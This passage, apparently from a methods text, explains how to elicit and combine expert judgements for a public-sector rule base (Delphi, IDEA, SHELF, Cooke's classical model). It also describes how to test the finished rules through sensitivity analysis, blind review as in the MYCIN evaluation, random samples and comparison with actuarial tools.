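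There was little sign that any member dominated. If anything, people were too stubborn, typically changing only three of their 13 best estimates. But the discussion took place by email, through a facilitator, over ten days, so the result is weak evidence about how people would behave in a face-to-face meeting with the head of their unit.

The study also had no control group that revised its answers without discussion, and a second attempt can help by itself. The chapter in Sutherland's book cites an experiment in which people gave a second estimate after considering why their first might be wrong. Averaging a person's two estimates improved accuracy by 4.1 percentage points, more than half of the 7 points gained by averaging the estimates of two different people.

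Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, collected trials comparing Delphi with other ways of using a group. Delphi was more accurate than simply averaging separate answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. It was more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one, and tied in two. If the methods were equally good, a split as lopsided as 12 to 2 would occur by chance about 1% of the time, and one as lopsided as 5 to 1 about 22% of the time. The evidence that feedback improves on simple averaging is therefore stronger than the evidence that Delphi improves on discussion. These counts also don't show how large the differences in accuracy were.

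Rowe and Wright found that Delphi had no consistent advantage over other structured procedures. In a later experiment with 227 people, also described in Sutherland's book, Delphi and another structured format produced smaller errors than an unstructured meeting but differed little from each other. Using a structured format seems to matter more than which one is used.

### Whether the experts should talk at all

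The argument for keeping experts apart is that discussion makes their errors more alike, so averaging removes less of the error. Suppose discussion raises the correlation between five experts' errors from 0.3 to 0.6. By the formula in the section on choosing experts, the variance of their average rises from 0.44σ² to 0.68σ², where σ is one expert's typical error. Discussion would then have to reduce each expert's typical error by about 20% for the average to be as accurate as it was without discussion, since √(0.44/0.68) ≈ 0.80.

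A discussion can easily do better than the median of separate answers when someone has misread the question or when members hold different evidence, as the court clerk and the debt adviser do. But five caseworkers from the same unit who have all seen the same files have little to tell each other, and they can still influence each other a great deal. For them, it is probably enough to hold a short meeting to make sure everyone understands the question, then collect separate answers and take the median.

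Having members write their answers, discuss them and then write again keeps most of the benefits of both writing and discussion. It takes perhaps half an hour longer than an ordinary meeting, and the office can go back to the first answers because they are on paper.

The facilitator can also arrange for disagreement, for example by asking a member to argue against the favoured rule. The head of the unit is a good choice, since nobody then has to contradict her. A meta-analysis of five studies, cited in Sutherland's book, found that a devil's advocate improved decisions by between 0.13 and 0.64 standard deviations. Having two sides defend rival plans produced a smaller benefit that could have been due to chance.

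### Which protocol for which constraint

In a report for a task force of ISPOR, a professional society for health economics, Soares and colleagues compared Delphi, IDEA and SHELF with two other protocols. The classical model weights experts by their accuracy on test questions. In the standard form of the protocol from Britain's Medical Research Council (MRC), an analyst questions each expert separately and averages the answers. The task force's suggestions follow, slightly shortened.

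| Constraint | Suggestion |
|---|---|
| The decision is urgent, or experts must answer during a live meeting | MRC |
| Hardly any evidence exists | SHELF, or MRC with a consensus discussion |
| The aim is to find out where more research is needed | Avoid methods that push experts towards consensus |
| Many experts must take part so that others accept the result | Delphi or IDEA |
| A local body has little money or staff | MRC or SHELF, which come with software |
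| There are many quantities, or complicated ones | MRC |

These are considered opinions, and Soares and colleagues say that there is "little to no empirical evidence" for choosing one method over another. Their advice is also not entirely consistent. For large panels, they recommend Delphi or IDEA in their summary box but Delphi or SHELF in the main text. SHELF looks like the wrong choice there, since O'Hagan recommends no more than about eight experts. For bodies with few resources, they recommend SHELF in the box but IDEA, which needs no special software, in the text.

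The third row matters most for a rule base. If the office wants to know whether its caseworkers disagree about evictions, a procedure that ends in agreement will hide the answer. For a panel of six to eight people estimating a dozen numbers, IDEA on paper in a single afternoon seems a reasonable default. The office might prefer SHELF for one or two numbers that affect the outcome of many cases, if it can find an experienced facilitator.

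### Adapting the protocols to yes-or-no rules

All three protocols were designed for quantities, but much of a rule base consists of statements that a panel either accepts or rejects. Hanea, Hilton and colleagues (2022), in *Co‐designing and building an expert‐elicited non‐parametric Bayesian network model*, faced this problem when they modelled the spread of an oyster parasite. They used IDEA for more than 100 numbers, but settled the structure of the model in looser workshops. They reasoned that no formula can combine qualitative judgements, so experts have to try to reach consensus on them.

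That is true of a diagram or the wording of a rule. It is less true of a finished proposal, because a panel can vote on it in secret, discuss it and vote again. Suppose the proposal is "if the tenant has signed a repayment plan with the landlord, then give no points for eviction risk". The rule makes sense only if landlords keep to such plans and tenants keep up the instalments. Three members vote:

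| | Landlords keep to plans | Tenants keep up instalments | Adopt the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt adviser | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Court clerk | No | Yes | No |
| Caseworker | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Even when every member is consistent, a majority of the panel can accept both reasons for a rule and still reject the rule that follows from them. In that case, whoever chooses whether the panel votes on the reasons or on the rule decides the outcome, and a secret ballot does not prevent this form of dominance. The office should fix the order of voting before it sees any answers.

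The panel can often avoid the problem by identifying the number that the rule depends on. Here the factual question is how many of 100 tenants with a repayment plan still face eviction within six months, which the panel can estimate with any of the three protocols. For the probability of a single event, the IDEA guide recommends asking for the lowest plausible probability, the highest, and then a best guess. The people responsible for the grants should decide how low the figure must be before the office withholds the points, because that is a question of values.

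Some rules will still need a vote. A workable procedure, borrowed mostly from IDEA, is this:

1. Each member privately votes yes, no or "yes, with a change", and writes down a reason and one case in which the rule would go wrong.
2. The engineer lists the reasons without names. Each appears once, however many people gave it, and those that came from a single member go first.
3. The panel discusses the list, and the most senior member speaks last.
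4. Everyone votes again in private. The rule passes if it reaches a majority that the office fixed beforehand, such as five votes out of seven.
5. The engineer records both votes, the reasons of those who still object, and the evidence that would settle the matter.

Suppose the panel votes four to three for the repayment-plan rule, then six to one in a second vote. The court clerk still objects because one large housing company goes to court after a single late instalment. If the objection is recorded along with the decision to adopt the rule, the office can check that company's court cases and add an exception if the clerk is right. When a tenant later complains, a reviewer can also see that the panel knew about the danger.

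### Signs of dominance in the records

None of this is visible afterwards unless the office keeps every member's first and second answers and can match them. Codenames are enough, as long as someone outside the panel holds the key. The simplest measure is how far each member moved towards a particular colleague:

(second answer − first answer) / (colleague's first answer − own first answer)

In the opening example, this measure is 0.5 for all four members, while the head of the unit did not move. Such a pattern deserves a closer look, but she may have had the best evidence. The measure is also of little use when the suspected member's first answer lies near the middle, because people who move towards the group's average will also seem to be following her.

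| Sign | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| All revisions move towards one member, who stays put | She knew something that the others did not | Whether the notes mention any new evidence, and whether the others also follow her on subjects she knows less about |
| The group's final range is much narrower than the private answers suggest | Members had understood the question differently | Whether the notes mention a misunderstanding |
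| A reason that one member wrote down never came up in the discussion | The member no longer believed it | The member's own account, in private |
| Everyone agreed aloud, but the second secret vote was split | Some members changed their minds afterwards | The reasons written on the ballots |

O'Hagan gives an example of the second sign from one of his own SHELF workshops, on long-term illness among people over 85 in Britain. The group put the probability of an increase of more than 4% at 0.2, although only one of the five experts had privately given a probability below 0.25. O'Hagan questioned the figure at the time, and the experts had reasons for keeping it, but nobody wrote them down, so a reader of the record cannot tell whether the group had reasons for the figure or gave way to one person.

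When the notes do not explain a suspicious pattern, the office can run its past cases through the rule twice, once with the median of the first answers and once with the final figure. If no decision changes, the office need not investigate further. In the opening example, the tenant with a child and no job gets the grant at 0.6 but not at 0.3, so the office needs eviction records, or a second panel that has not heard the first one's figures.

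## Weighting experts by their tested accuracy

A median or a simple average gives every panel member the same influence, even if some of them estimate much better than others. Reputation is a poor guide to who estimates well, so the analyst has to test the experts. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the classical model for this in the late 1980s. The experts answer calibration questions to which they don't know the answers, but the analyst does or soon will. The analyst then gives the experts who do well more weight on the questions that nobody can check.

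### The calibration score

For each question, the expert gives three values, chosen so that she sees a 5% chance that the truth lies below the lowest, a 50% chance that it lies below the middle one and a 95% chance that it lies below the highest. These values divide the scale into four intervals. If her probabilities are right, the truth should fall into these intervals in the proportions p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05) across the questions. The analyst calculates the actual proportions, s.

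Suppose the debt adviser and the head of the rent office's unit each answer ten questions.

| Where the truth fell | Expected (p) | Debt adviser (s) | Head of the unit (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% value | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Between the 5% and 50% values | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Between the 50% and 95% values | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Above the 95% value | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The adviser's 90% ranges contained the true value eight times out of ten, close to the expected nine. The head's ranges contained it only four times, so she is badly overconfident.

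The calibration score is the probability that an expert whose stated probabilities are all correct would, by chance, get proportions at least this far from p. For N questions it is

P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ))

where χ²₃ is a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom, a standard yardstick for gaps between observed and expected counts. The sum is zero when s equals p and grows as the two diverge.

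- Debt adviser: 20 × [0.2 ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.8 ln(0.4/0.45)] = 0.89, which gives a score of 0.83.
- Head of the unit: 20 × [0.6 ln(0.3/0.05) + 0.4 ln(0.2/0.45)] = 15.0, which gives a score of 0.0018.

*An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) warns against reading much into differences between good scores. The highest possible score on ten questions is 0.83, because a perfect score would require 5% of the answers, or half a question, to fall in each outer interval. The paper describes two experts who gave the same ranges on ten questions, except that one of them got four medians exactly right. The scoring rule counts a true value equal to the median as falling in the interval below it, so this expert's proportions became (0.1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1) and the score fell from 0.83 to 0.39.

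Ten questions are also too few to detect moderate overconfidence. An expert with the proportions (0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2), whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time, scores 0.10, and analysts usually call an expert inaccurate only when the score is below 0.05. With the same proportions on 20 questions, the expert would score 0.006.

### Information, cut-off and weight

An expert could achieve good calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the model also rewards narrow ones. The information score for a question is

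Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ)

where rᵢ is the share of the whole scale that interval i covers. The scale normally runs from the lowest to the highest value that any expert gives, or to the true answer if that lies outside, plus 10% at each end. For percentages the analyst can use 0 to 100.

For Rule 2, the experts estimate how many of 100 tenants who have missed two payments face eviction. If the adviser answers 20, 30 and 50, her intervals cover 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 of the scale, and her information score is 0.86. If the head answers 58, 60 and 63, the head's score is 2.40. Someone who answers 5, 50 and 95 scores zero, because those values spread the probability evenly over the scale.

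The analyst averages each expert's information over the calibration questions and computes

weight = calibration × information, if calibration is at least α, and otherwise 0

and then divides by the sum of all the weights. If the two women's averages are also 0.86 and 2.40, the adviser gets 0.83 × 0.86 = 0.71 and the head gets 0.0018 × 2.40 = 0.004. The head's share is 0.6%, although her ranges are far more informative. Calibration scores often differ by factors of hundreds or thousands and information scores by a factor of two or three, so information matters mainly between experts who are about equally well calibrated.

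The cut-off α is included so that experts maximise their expected score in the long run only by stating what they really believe, as Cooke (2016) proves in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*. The proof does not determine how high α should be, so the analyst tries each expert's calibration score as the cut-off, scores each resulting combination as if it were another expert, and keeps the one with the highest product of calibration and information. In a common variant, the analyst uses each expert's information score for the particular question, so that experts count for less where they give wide ranges.

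To combine the answers, the analyst spreads each expert's probability evenly within her intervals and takes a weighted average of the resulting distributions. The median for Rule 2 is 54 with equal weights and 30 with performance weights. A tenant who has missed two payments, has a child and has lost a job scores 7.7 under equal weights and gets the grant, but scores 6.5 under performance weights and does not.

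Averaging the experts' 5% and 95% values directly is simpler but makes the result overconfident. If one expert's range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the average is 5 to 6, a narrow range that both experts consider very unlikely.

### Whether the weights predict better

Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* describes 33 studies in which fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate, so experts do need testing. But weighting such experts equally also produces well-calibrated combinations, because their narrow ranges fall in different places and add up to a wide one. Weighting by tested accuracy should therefore be compared with equal weighting.

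Performance weights nearly always score better than equal weights on the questions used to set them. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that they gave a higher product of calibration and information in 32 of 33 studies. This comparison favours performance weights because it tests them on the same questions that set them. In 2008 the decision analyst Robert Clemen asked whether the advantage would hold for other questions. He removed one calibration question at a time, computed the weights from the rest and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, but a result at least that good would occur by chance about 21% of the time, and Clemen had not chosen the studies at random. Lin and Cheng repeated the test on 28 studies and found a significant advantage, then on 40 and found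 no significant advantage. Cooke points out that many of their figures do not match the published results for the same studies.

Cooke also objects to the test itself. Suppose that one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and half of the tosses come up heads. The two experts then deserve equal weight, and their combined prediction is 50%. If the analyst removes one toss that came up tails, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the combination gives tails a probability of only 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Removing a toss that came up heads has the opposite effect, so the combination always underestimates the probability of the outcome that was removed. The argument is sound, though it uses a simplified form of weighting. It also reveals a weakness, since an expert's influence should not depend so heavily on one question.

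Colson and Cooke therefore set the weights using 80% of the questions and tested them on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split (45 splits for ten questions). *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions.

| Test | Comparisons | Performance weights ahead |
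|---|---|---|
| Same questions for setting and testing the weights | 33 | 32 |
| One question removed at a time (Clemen) | 14 | 9 |
| Half of the questions used to predict the other half | 26 | 20 |
| 80% of the questions used to predict the other 20% | 33 | 26 |
| The same test, with 16 more studies | 49 | 42 |

If the two methods were equally good, a result as lopsided as 26 out of 33 would occur about once in 1,000 times, and 42 out of 49 far more rarely. The advantage is real, but it is measured by the same product of calibration and information that the weights are designed to maximise. In the 49 studies, equal weights had the better average calibration score on new questions, 0.54 against 0.43. Performance weights won on the combined measure because their ranges were narrower. In a study of surgical procedures, performance weights beat equal weights on the questions used to set them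 but lost on new ones, whatever share of the questions the researchers used for each purpose.

A narrower range is valuable to someone who plans for the worst case, such as an engineer designing a dike, but a rule usually needs only one number. Cooke and colleagues also compared the errors of such single predictions. When they averaged the experts' medians, the typical error was 1.65 times as large as with performance weights and 1.46 times as large as with an equally weighted average of the full distributions. Averaging the full distributions equally therefore gave errors only about 13% larger than performance weights did. An office can get most of the improvement by asking experts for ranges and averaging the full distributions with equal weights, without testing anyone.

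Experts differ in ways that last from one question to the next. Cooke and colleagues tested whether luck could explain the differences between experts on ten or fifteen questions, as defenders of equal weights could also argue, by shuffling each panel's answers among its members 1,000 times. If luck explained the differences, the real panel's average calibration score should have been in the top 5% of the shuffled ones in two or three of the 49 studies. It was there in 20. The researchers estimated that luck might still be a sufficient explanation in about a fifth of the studies.

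Cooke and colleagues argue that if equal weights were as good as performance weights, shuffling the answers would make no difference. That doesn't follow, because experts can differ in skill even when a short test measures the difference too poorly to set useful weights. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 questions, the researchers set the weights with 13 of the questions, in all 560 possible ways. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 1 depending on which questions the researchers had used. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the cross-validation supports the method but not any particular set of weights.

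### When equal weights are enough

Two studies applied the classical model to experts who had already used the IDEA protocol, in which they estimate privately, discuss and estimate again. In *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues applied the model to predictions that 58 people in eight groups had made about events on the Great Barrier Reef. The table gives the typical group's scores on the 13 questions.

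| Method | Calibration | Information | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging the experts' values directly | 0.10 | 1.51 | 0.14 |
| Averaging distributions, equal weights | 0.36 | 1.14 | 0.41 |
| Averaging distributions, performance weights with the best cut-off | 0.36 | 1.56–1.68 | 0.50–0.60 |

The averaging method affected calibration more than the weighting of experts did. The comparison also favours performance weights, because it used the same 13 questions to set the weights and to test them. Hemming and colleagues conclude that performance weights can help but are not guaranteed to, and that equal weights are an effective choice when money or time is short.

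Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues worked with Australia's Department of Defence on the expected losses of a new aircraft (*Improving expert forecasts in reliability. Application and evidence for structured elicitation protocols*). Before the discussion, the typical expert's 90% ranges contained the truth 36% of the time. The equally weighted combination's ranges contained it 93% of the time. The product of calibration and information was 0.41 for this combination, at most 0.10 for any individual, and 0.55 to 0.71 for the various performance weights. Equal weights therefore achieved more than half of the gain that performance weights made over the best individual, again on a test that favours performance weights.

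Weighting by performance also takes a lot of work. Someone has to find or write the calibration questions, preferably interview the experts individually, and explain chi-square probabilities to a manager who must defend the result. Cooke and colleagues consider finding qualified analysts the hardest part. In a rent office, a caseworker may also resent learning that her estimate was given no weight.

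Equal weights therefore seem the better default for most numbers in a rule base. Testing the experts is worthwhile for a few numbers that affect thousands of cases, especially if the private estimates differ widely. Even then, the analyst should calculate the result with both equal and accuracy-based weights. If every expert has a calibration score below about 0.0001, the model may give all the weight to the least bad of them, and Hanea and Nane recommend equal weights then.

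The evidence also comes almost entirely from quantities that can take any value on a scale. Analysts need far more calibration questions to measure an expert's skill at judging the probability of a single event, such as whether one landlord will go to court. In *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) looked for ways to weight experts without testing them, such as giving more weight to people who reasoned more thoroughly or were more willing to change their minds. Most of these methods did better than a simple average or median, but there was very little difference between them. An office can often avoid the problem by asking experts to estimate a number out of 100 tenants instead of a probability for one.

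### Judgements that have no known answer

Cooke and colleagues describe expert judgement as a way to get the results of measurements that are possible in principle but not in practice. The question behind Rule 2 fits this description. But no measurement, even in principle, could establish the relative importance of a child in the home and a lost job, so the analyst has nothing to score the experts' answers against.

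Applying one set of weights to the whole rule base would let the debt adviser in the example decide the office's priorities almost alone because she is good at estimating percentages. That skill gives her no better claim than anyone else to say which tenants deserve help. Cooke's list of applications includes a separate technique for people's preferences, probabilistic inversion, which looks for a spread of priorities that would reproduce the choices people actually make.

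Even on factual matters, a calibration score measures skill at only one type of task. Hanea and Nane see no reason to expect that people who do well at one type of task will do well at another. They cite two studies in which the experts who were better at giving ranges tended to be worse at judging how strongly two quantities were related. The head of the unit may give terrible ranges but be the one who remembers that the form has no question about illness, so she should keep her full say when the panel lists criteria and looks for exceptions.

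If a score predicts something, such as fraud, the analyst can ask experts for the frequencies behind a criterion's weight. DUO's staff could have estimated how many of 100 vocational students with the higher grant were living at home, and done the same for university students. The analyst can score these estimates for accuracy and weight them, which isn't possible with a statement like "education counts 1.2".

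### Choosing calibration questions

The method assumes that experts who do well on the calibration questions will also do well on the real ones. Hanea and Nane rank the questions by subject and by whether the answer already exists. The examples apply their ranking to Rule 2.

| | Answer not yet known to anyone | Answer already on record |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject | Best: what percentage of next month's eviction cases will end in a settlement? | Acceptable: what percentage did so last spring? |
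| Neighbouring subject | Acceptable: what percentage of households behind with their electricity bills will be cut off next month? | Last resort: what percentage were cut off last spring? |

The recommended minimum is 15 test questions for up to 35 real ones. The test questions should have the same format as the real ones and require judgement instead of memory. One or two people who know the field should review them, and those people cannot then serve on the panel. Quantities close to zero leave little room for a low estimate. If an expert's best guess is that one of ten tenants will lose their home, the only lower whole number she can give as her 5% value is zero, and the true number cannot fall below zero. Asking about 1,000 tenants avoids this problem.

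The Australian defence study shows how easily test questions can be flawed. Ten of them asked for ratios, although the real questions asked for numbers of aircraft, and some experts could not tell which quantity to divide by which. Two questions asked for the same thing. Several experts followed links in the questionnaire and looked up answers because they thought they were supposed to. The researchers excluded 11 of the 20 participants from the weighting because those participants had looked up or already knew at least one answer. The remaining nine were all men, so a flaw in the test had introduced expert-selection bias by changing the composition of the panel.

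The choice of topics can have the same effect without anyone noticing. If most of the rent office's questions come from court files, the court clerk will probably do best and the debt adviser may get no weight, even on how tenants catch up with their rent. The analyst can check for this by scoring the experts on each topic separately. If the ranking changes completely from topic to topic, a single set of weights is hard to justify, and separate panels or equal weights are safer.

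Weighting does the most harm when the answer to a calibration question is itself biased. Suppose DUO had asked its investigators what percentage of students with the higher grant were abusing it, and had taken the answer from its own checks in 2014. The "correct" figure would have been 38.9%, while the random sample from that year gave 3.6%. An investigator who greatly overestimated abuse would have scored well, and one who estimated 2% to 6% would have scored badly. The weights would then have given the most influence over the rule base to the people who shared the bias in the files, and the test results would have appeared to confirm their accuracy. Calibration answers therefore have to come from complete records or random samples, and the office should publish the questions with their sources so that outsiders can check them.

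## Testing the finished rule base

Even well-chosen experts can produce a faulty rule base, because rules interact in ways that people miss when they judge each rule separately. The cheapest test needs only the rules. Others need outside experts, randomly drawn cases, records of outcomes, or data on groups. Running the tests in roughly that order saves money, because the office can drop some criteria in an afternoon instead of first spending months collecting data on them.

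### Changing the numbers and counting the decisions

In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst changes one number in the rule base, runs the same cases again and counts how many decisions change. The rent office's score distinguishes only eight kinds of applicant, since each of its three criteria either applies or doesn't. Lowering the weight for children from 3 to 2 changes the decision for one kind, the one Vera belongs to. But if 240 of last year's 1,000 applications were of that kind, the change would reverse 240 decisions, so where the office has real applications, it should count those rather than kinds of applicant.

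DUO could have run this test on its fraud profile without data on any student. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) print the full score table in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*. It contains 160 combinations of education, age and known distance from the parents, and half of them score at least 60, which DUO treated as high risk. The counts below come from recalculating that table with R3, the adjustment for age discrepancies, set to zero.

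| Change to the rule | Combinations that gain or lose the high-risk label |
|---|---|
| Lower the cut-off from 60 to 55 | 3 |
| Raise the cut-off from 60 to 65 | 9 |
| Give every type of education the factor 1.0 | 10 |
| Ignore age (use the average points for each distance) | 17 |
| Ignore distance (use the average points for each age group) | 62 |

Distance has by far the most influence, so it was the criterion for which DUO most needed evidence. When the education factor is removed, five vocational combinations lose the label and five university ones gain it. DUO could therefore have dropped this criterion, which nobody had justified, without changing most labels. However, the counts weight every combination equally, even though some contain far more students than others. Education also affected the order of students within the high-risk group, which this test does not measure.

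A sensitivity analysis shows which numbers most affect the system's conclusions, but not whether those numbers are right. Changing one number at a time can also hide an error that the numbers share. If the experts tend to overstate every certainty, the analyst should lower all the certainties together. The rounding test on MYCIN did not do this.

The same cases are useful whenever someone edits the rules. *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter by MYCIN's developers, recommends keeping old cases and rerunning them after each change, because a new rule can spoil decisions that used to be good. Suppose the rent office adds 2 points for serious illness so that Tomas gets his grant. A tenant who is ill, has a child and has lost a job, but has missed only one payment, now scores 0 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 and gets a grant too. The office may want that result, but it should know about it before paying any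 grants under the new rule.

### Blind judgement by outside experts

MYCIN's developers had specialists judge the program's advice in three studies. In the first two, the judges approved of about 75% of it, which disappointed the developers, who wanted 90% before any clinical use. But the judges knew that the advice came from a computer, and one of them objected that a computer had no adequate sense of how sick the patient was. And nobody knew how much approval a human specialist's advice would have received.

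The third study removed both problems. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, describe the design:

1. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods and its knowledge of meningitis chose ten difficult meningitis cases from hospital records, with at least one tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial infection among them.
2. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed drugs from the same written summaries. The treatment that the patient had actually received made a tenth prescription for each case.
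3. Eight specialists from other institutions wrote down their own recommendation and then rated the ten prescriptions, which came in random order and in a uniform format. They did not know that one prescriber was a program.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases approved by most judges (of 10) | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
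| Highest-rated faculty member | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Actual treatment | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Average of five faculty members | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

The student's low score shows that the judges could tell good prescriptions from poor ones. MYCIN received 52 favourable ratings and the highest-rated faculty member received 50, so the study supports the claim that MYCIN performed as well as these specialists, but not that it performed better. It can't support much more than that because it included only ten cases.

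The judges were also an unreliable standard. Two judges picked at random would disagree in four cases out of ten about whether a prescription was acceptable. A later analysis in *The Problem of Evaluation* found 37 contradictions among the 800 ratings, such as a judge rejecting a prescription identical to their own. When the developers scored the judges' own recommendations in the same way, half the judges beat all ten prescribers, but the judges' average was still only 70%, so the 90% target had been unrealistic for anyone.

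The raw agreement rate can be misleadingly high, since two parties who give the usual answer in most cases will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. *Comparison of OneChoice AI-based clinical decision support recommendations with infectious disease specialists* reports that in Lima, a program's antibiotic advice matched physicians' prescriptions in 96.1% of cases, but the kappa was 0.70.

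Judges in a blind review cannot detect an error they share with the people who wrote the rules. Fraud investigators from another agency might well have approved DUO's profile, because it matched what investigators tend to believe. The rent office should therefore use debt advisers as judges, as well as caseworkers from other cities. It could give them 30 past applications, each with decisions from the rule base, three experienced caseworkers and a trainee, all typed in the same format. If the trainee scores as well as the experienced caseworkers, the test is too weak to show anything about the rules.

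### Testing each criterion on random cases

Experts' approval is a substitute for outcomes, but some rules can be checked against actual outcomes. The office's own files are the obvious source, but the rules were used to select the cases in them. DUO's checks, for example, produced results for only a few thousand of the 298,882 students in the data for 2014 and 2019.

Such files can even reverse the apparent effect of a criterion. Suppose the rent office checks every tenant who has missed an appointment or whose stated income is below the tax record. Among 1,000 tenants, the truth is as follows:

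| Tenants | Number | Understated their income |
|---|---|---|
| Missed an appointment only | 180 | 9 (5%) |
| Income discrepancy only | 80 | 16 (20%) |
| Both | 20 | 6 (30%) |
| Neither | 720 | 18 (2.5%) |

Of the 200 tenants who missed an appointment, 15 (7.5%) understated their income, compared with 34 of the other 800 (4.25%). Missing an appointment is therefore a weak warning sign. But the office never checks the 720 tenants in the last row, so its files cover only the 80 tenants who kept their appointments and had a discrepancy, along with those who missed one. Of those 80, 20% understated their income. An analyst who used those files would conclude that missing appointments is a sign of honesty.

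A decision can also prevent the outcome that would have tested it. *Preventing Delinquency Through Improved Child Protection Services* (2001), a bulletin from the US Justice Department's juvenile justice office (OJJDP), points out that when officials remove a child from a dangerous home, nobody can observe whether the child would have been harmed there. The rent office has the same problem with Rule 2. If its grants work, tenants who receive them keep their homes, so missed payments will look harmless. To test the rule, the office needs a random sample of tenants from before the scheme began, or from a similar city without such a scheme.

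Random cases are expensive because the outcomes are often rare. To compare two groups with true rates p₁ and p₂, the number of cases needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

| True rates | Cases needed per group |
|---|---|
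| 3% and 4% | about 5,300 |
| 3% and 6% | about 745 |
| 5% and 12.5% | about 220 |

The last row gives the rates that the rent office found earlier for tenants who kept and missed appointments. The office had 160 cases in the first group and 40 in the second, so it is unsurprising that it couldn't reach a firm conclusion. DUO's random samples contained only 387 and 293 students in total.

Telling a 3% rate from a 6% rate takes 1,490 checks if the office draws 745 people at random from each group, but about 2,800 if it draws at random from all applicants together and only one in five meets the criterion. Either way, most of the people checked will have done nothing wrong, including about 1,420 of the 1,490. An office that can't justify checking that many people should probably not use a criterion supported only by a difference of this size.

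### Comparing the experts' rules with rules fitted to data

A rule base can pass all these tests and still do worse than a simple formula fitted to past cases. Child protection offers the most direct comparison, because its agencies have used both expert-built tools and fitted formulas. In a consensus-based tool, experts choose the risk factors, and a caseworker rates them and judges the overall risk. In an actuarial tool, the factors and their points come from statistical links between features of past cases and later maltreatment.

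Baird and Wagner (2000), in *Relative Validity of Actuarial- and Consensus-Based Risk Assessment Systems*, compared two consensus-based tools with an actuarial one. According to Barber, Trocmé and colleagues (2007), in *The Reliability and Predictive Validity of Consensus-Based Risk Assessment*, readers used the tools to sort 1,400 cases from four American states into low, medium and high risk, and the researchers checked for new investigations and confirmed maltreatment over the next 18 months. The actuarial tool separated the risk groups substantially better. In a related study of 80 cases, readers also agreed with each other more often when they used the actuarial tool, though they still disagreed a lot.

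The comparison was not independent, because the Children's Research Center, which ran it, had developed the actuarial tool from Michigan. The consensus-based tools came from Washington State and Fresno, California. According to OJJDP, to build an actuarial tool, the center's staff and the agency list possible risk factors from research and experience, code about 1,000 case files for them, and keep the factors that best divide families by what happened later. This method still relies on experts to suggest criteria but uses case data to select among them.

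The center's tool for California shows how well this can work. Over two years, investigators confirmed new maltreatment in fewer than 8% of the families rated low-risk and in 44% of those rated very high-risk. Since more than half of the very high-risk families had no new confirmed case, that rating is a reason to offer help but weak grounds for removing a child.

Barber and colleagues tested Ontario's version of a consensus-based tool, which has 22 factors chosen by experts. The caseworker gives an overall rating from 1 to 5 instead of adding up points. They followed 1,118 closed cases and found new confirmed maltreatment in about a quarter of them. The rate was 25.5% among families whose rating had not improved while their case was open, and 22.4% among those whose rating had improved by three levels or more. When three readers independently rated 132 of the files, they agreed on the overall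 rating less than half the time.

Barber and colleagues conclude that the overall rating did not predict new maltreatment, which is somewhat stronger than their figures allow. Families initially rated 4 or 5 suffered new maltreatment at an estimated 2.25 times the rate of families rated 1 (the text gives 1.42 for the same comparison), but the confidence interval runs from 0.83 to 6.14, so the tool could be useless or quite useful. The study also covered only closed cases, and workers may have decided to close a case and then entered a low rating to match. The researchers acknowledge this problem, which also arises when a rule is tested on the files it selected.

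Later evidence is consistent with Baird and Wagner. *Predicting child maltreatment*, a meta-analysis by Van der Put, Assink and Boekhout van Solinge (2017), found that actuarial tools outperformed those that rely on clinical judgement. Washington State itself stopped using its consensus-based tool in October 2007 and later had its workers complete the actuarial form, according to WSIPP, the state's public-policy research institute.

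These comparisons probably understate how well an automated rule base would perform. In the consensus-based tools, experts chose the factors without testing them, and caseworkers combined the factors in their heads. A rule base avoids the second weakness because it always combines its criteria in the same way. Dawes's results with equal weights suggest that this consistency alone improves predictions considerably. None of the child-welfare studies compared an expert's fixed formula with a fitted one, which is the comparison the rent office would need.

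Fitted rules also reproduce flaws in the records. California's tool gives a family up to two points on its neglect scale and up to three on its abuse scale for earlier reports. A family whose neighbours report it often will score higher even if the reports were unfounded, and the resulting attention may lead to more confirmed cases. An actuarial version of DUO's profile, fitted to DUO's own checks, would have reproduced the preferences of the staff who chose whom to visit.

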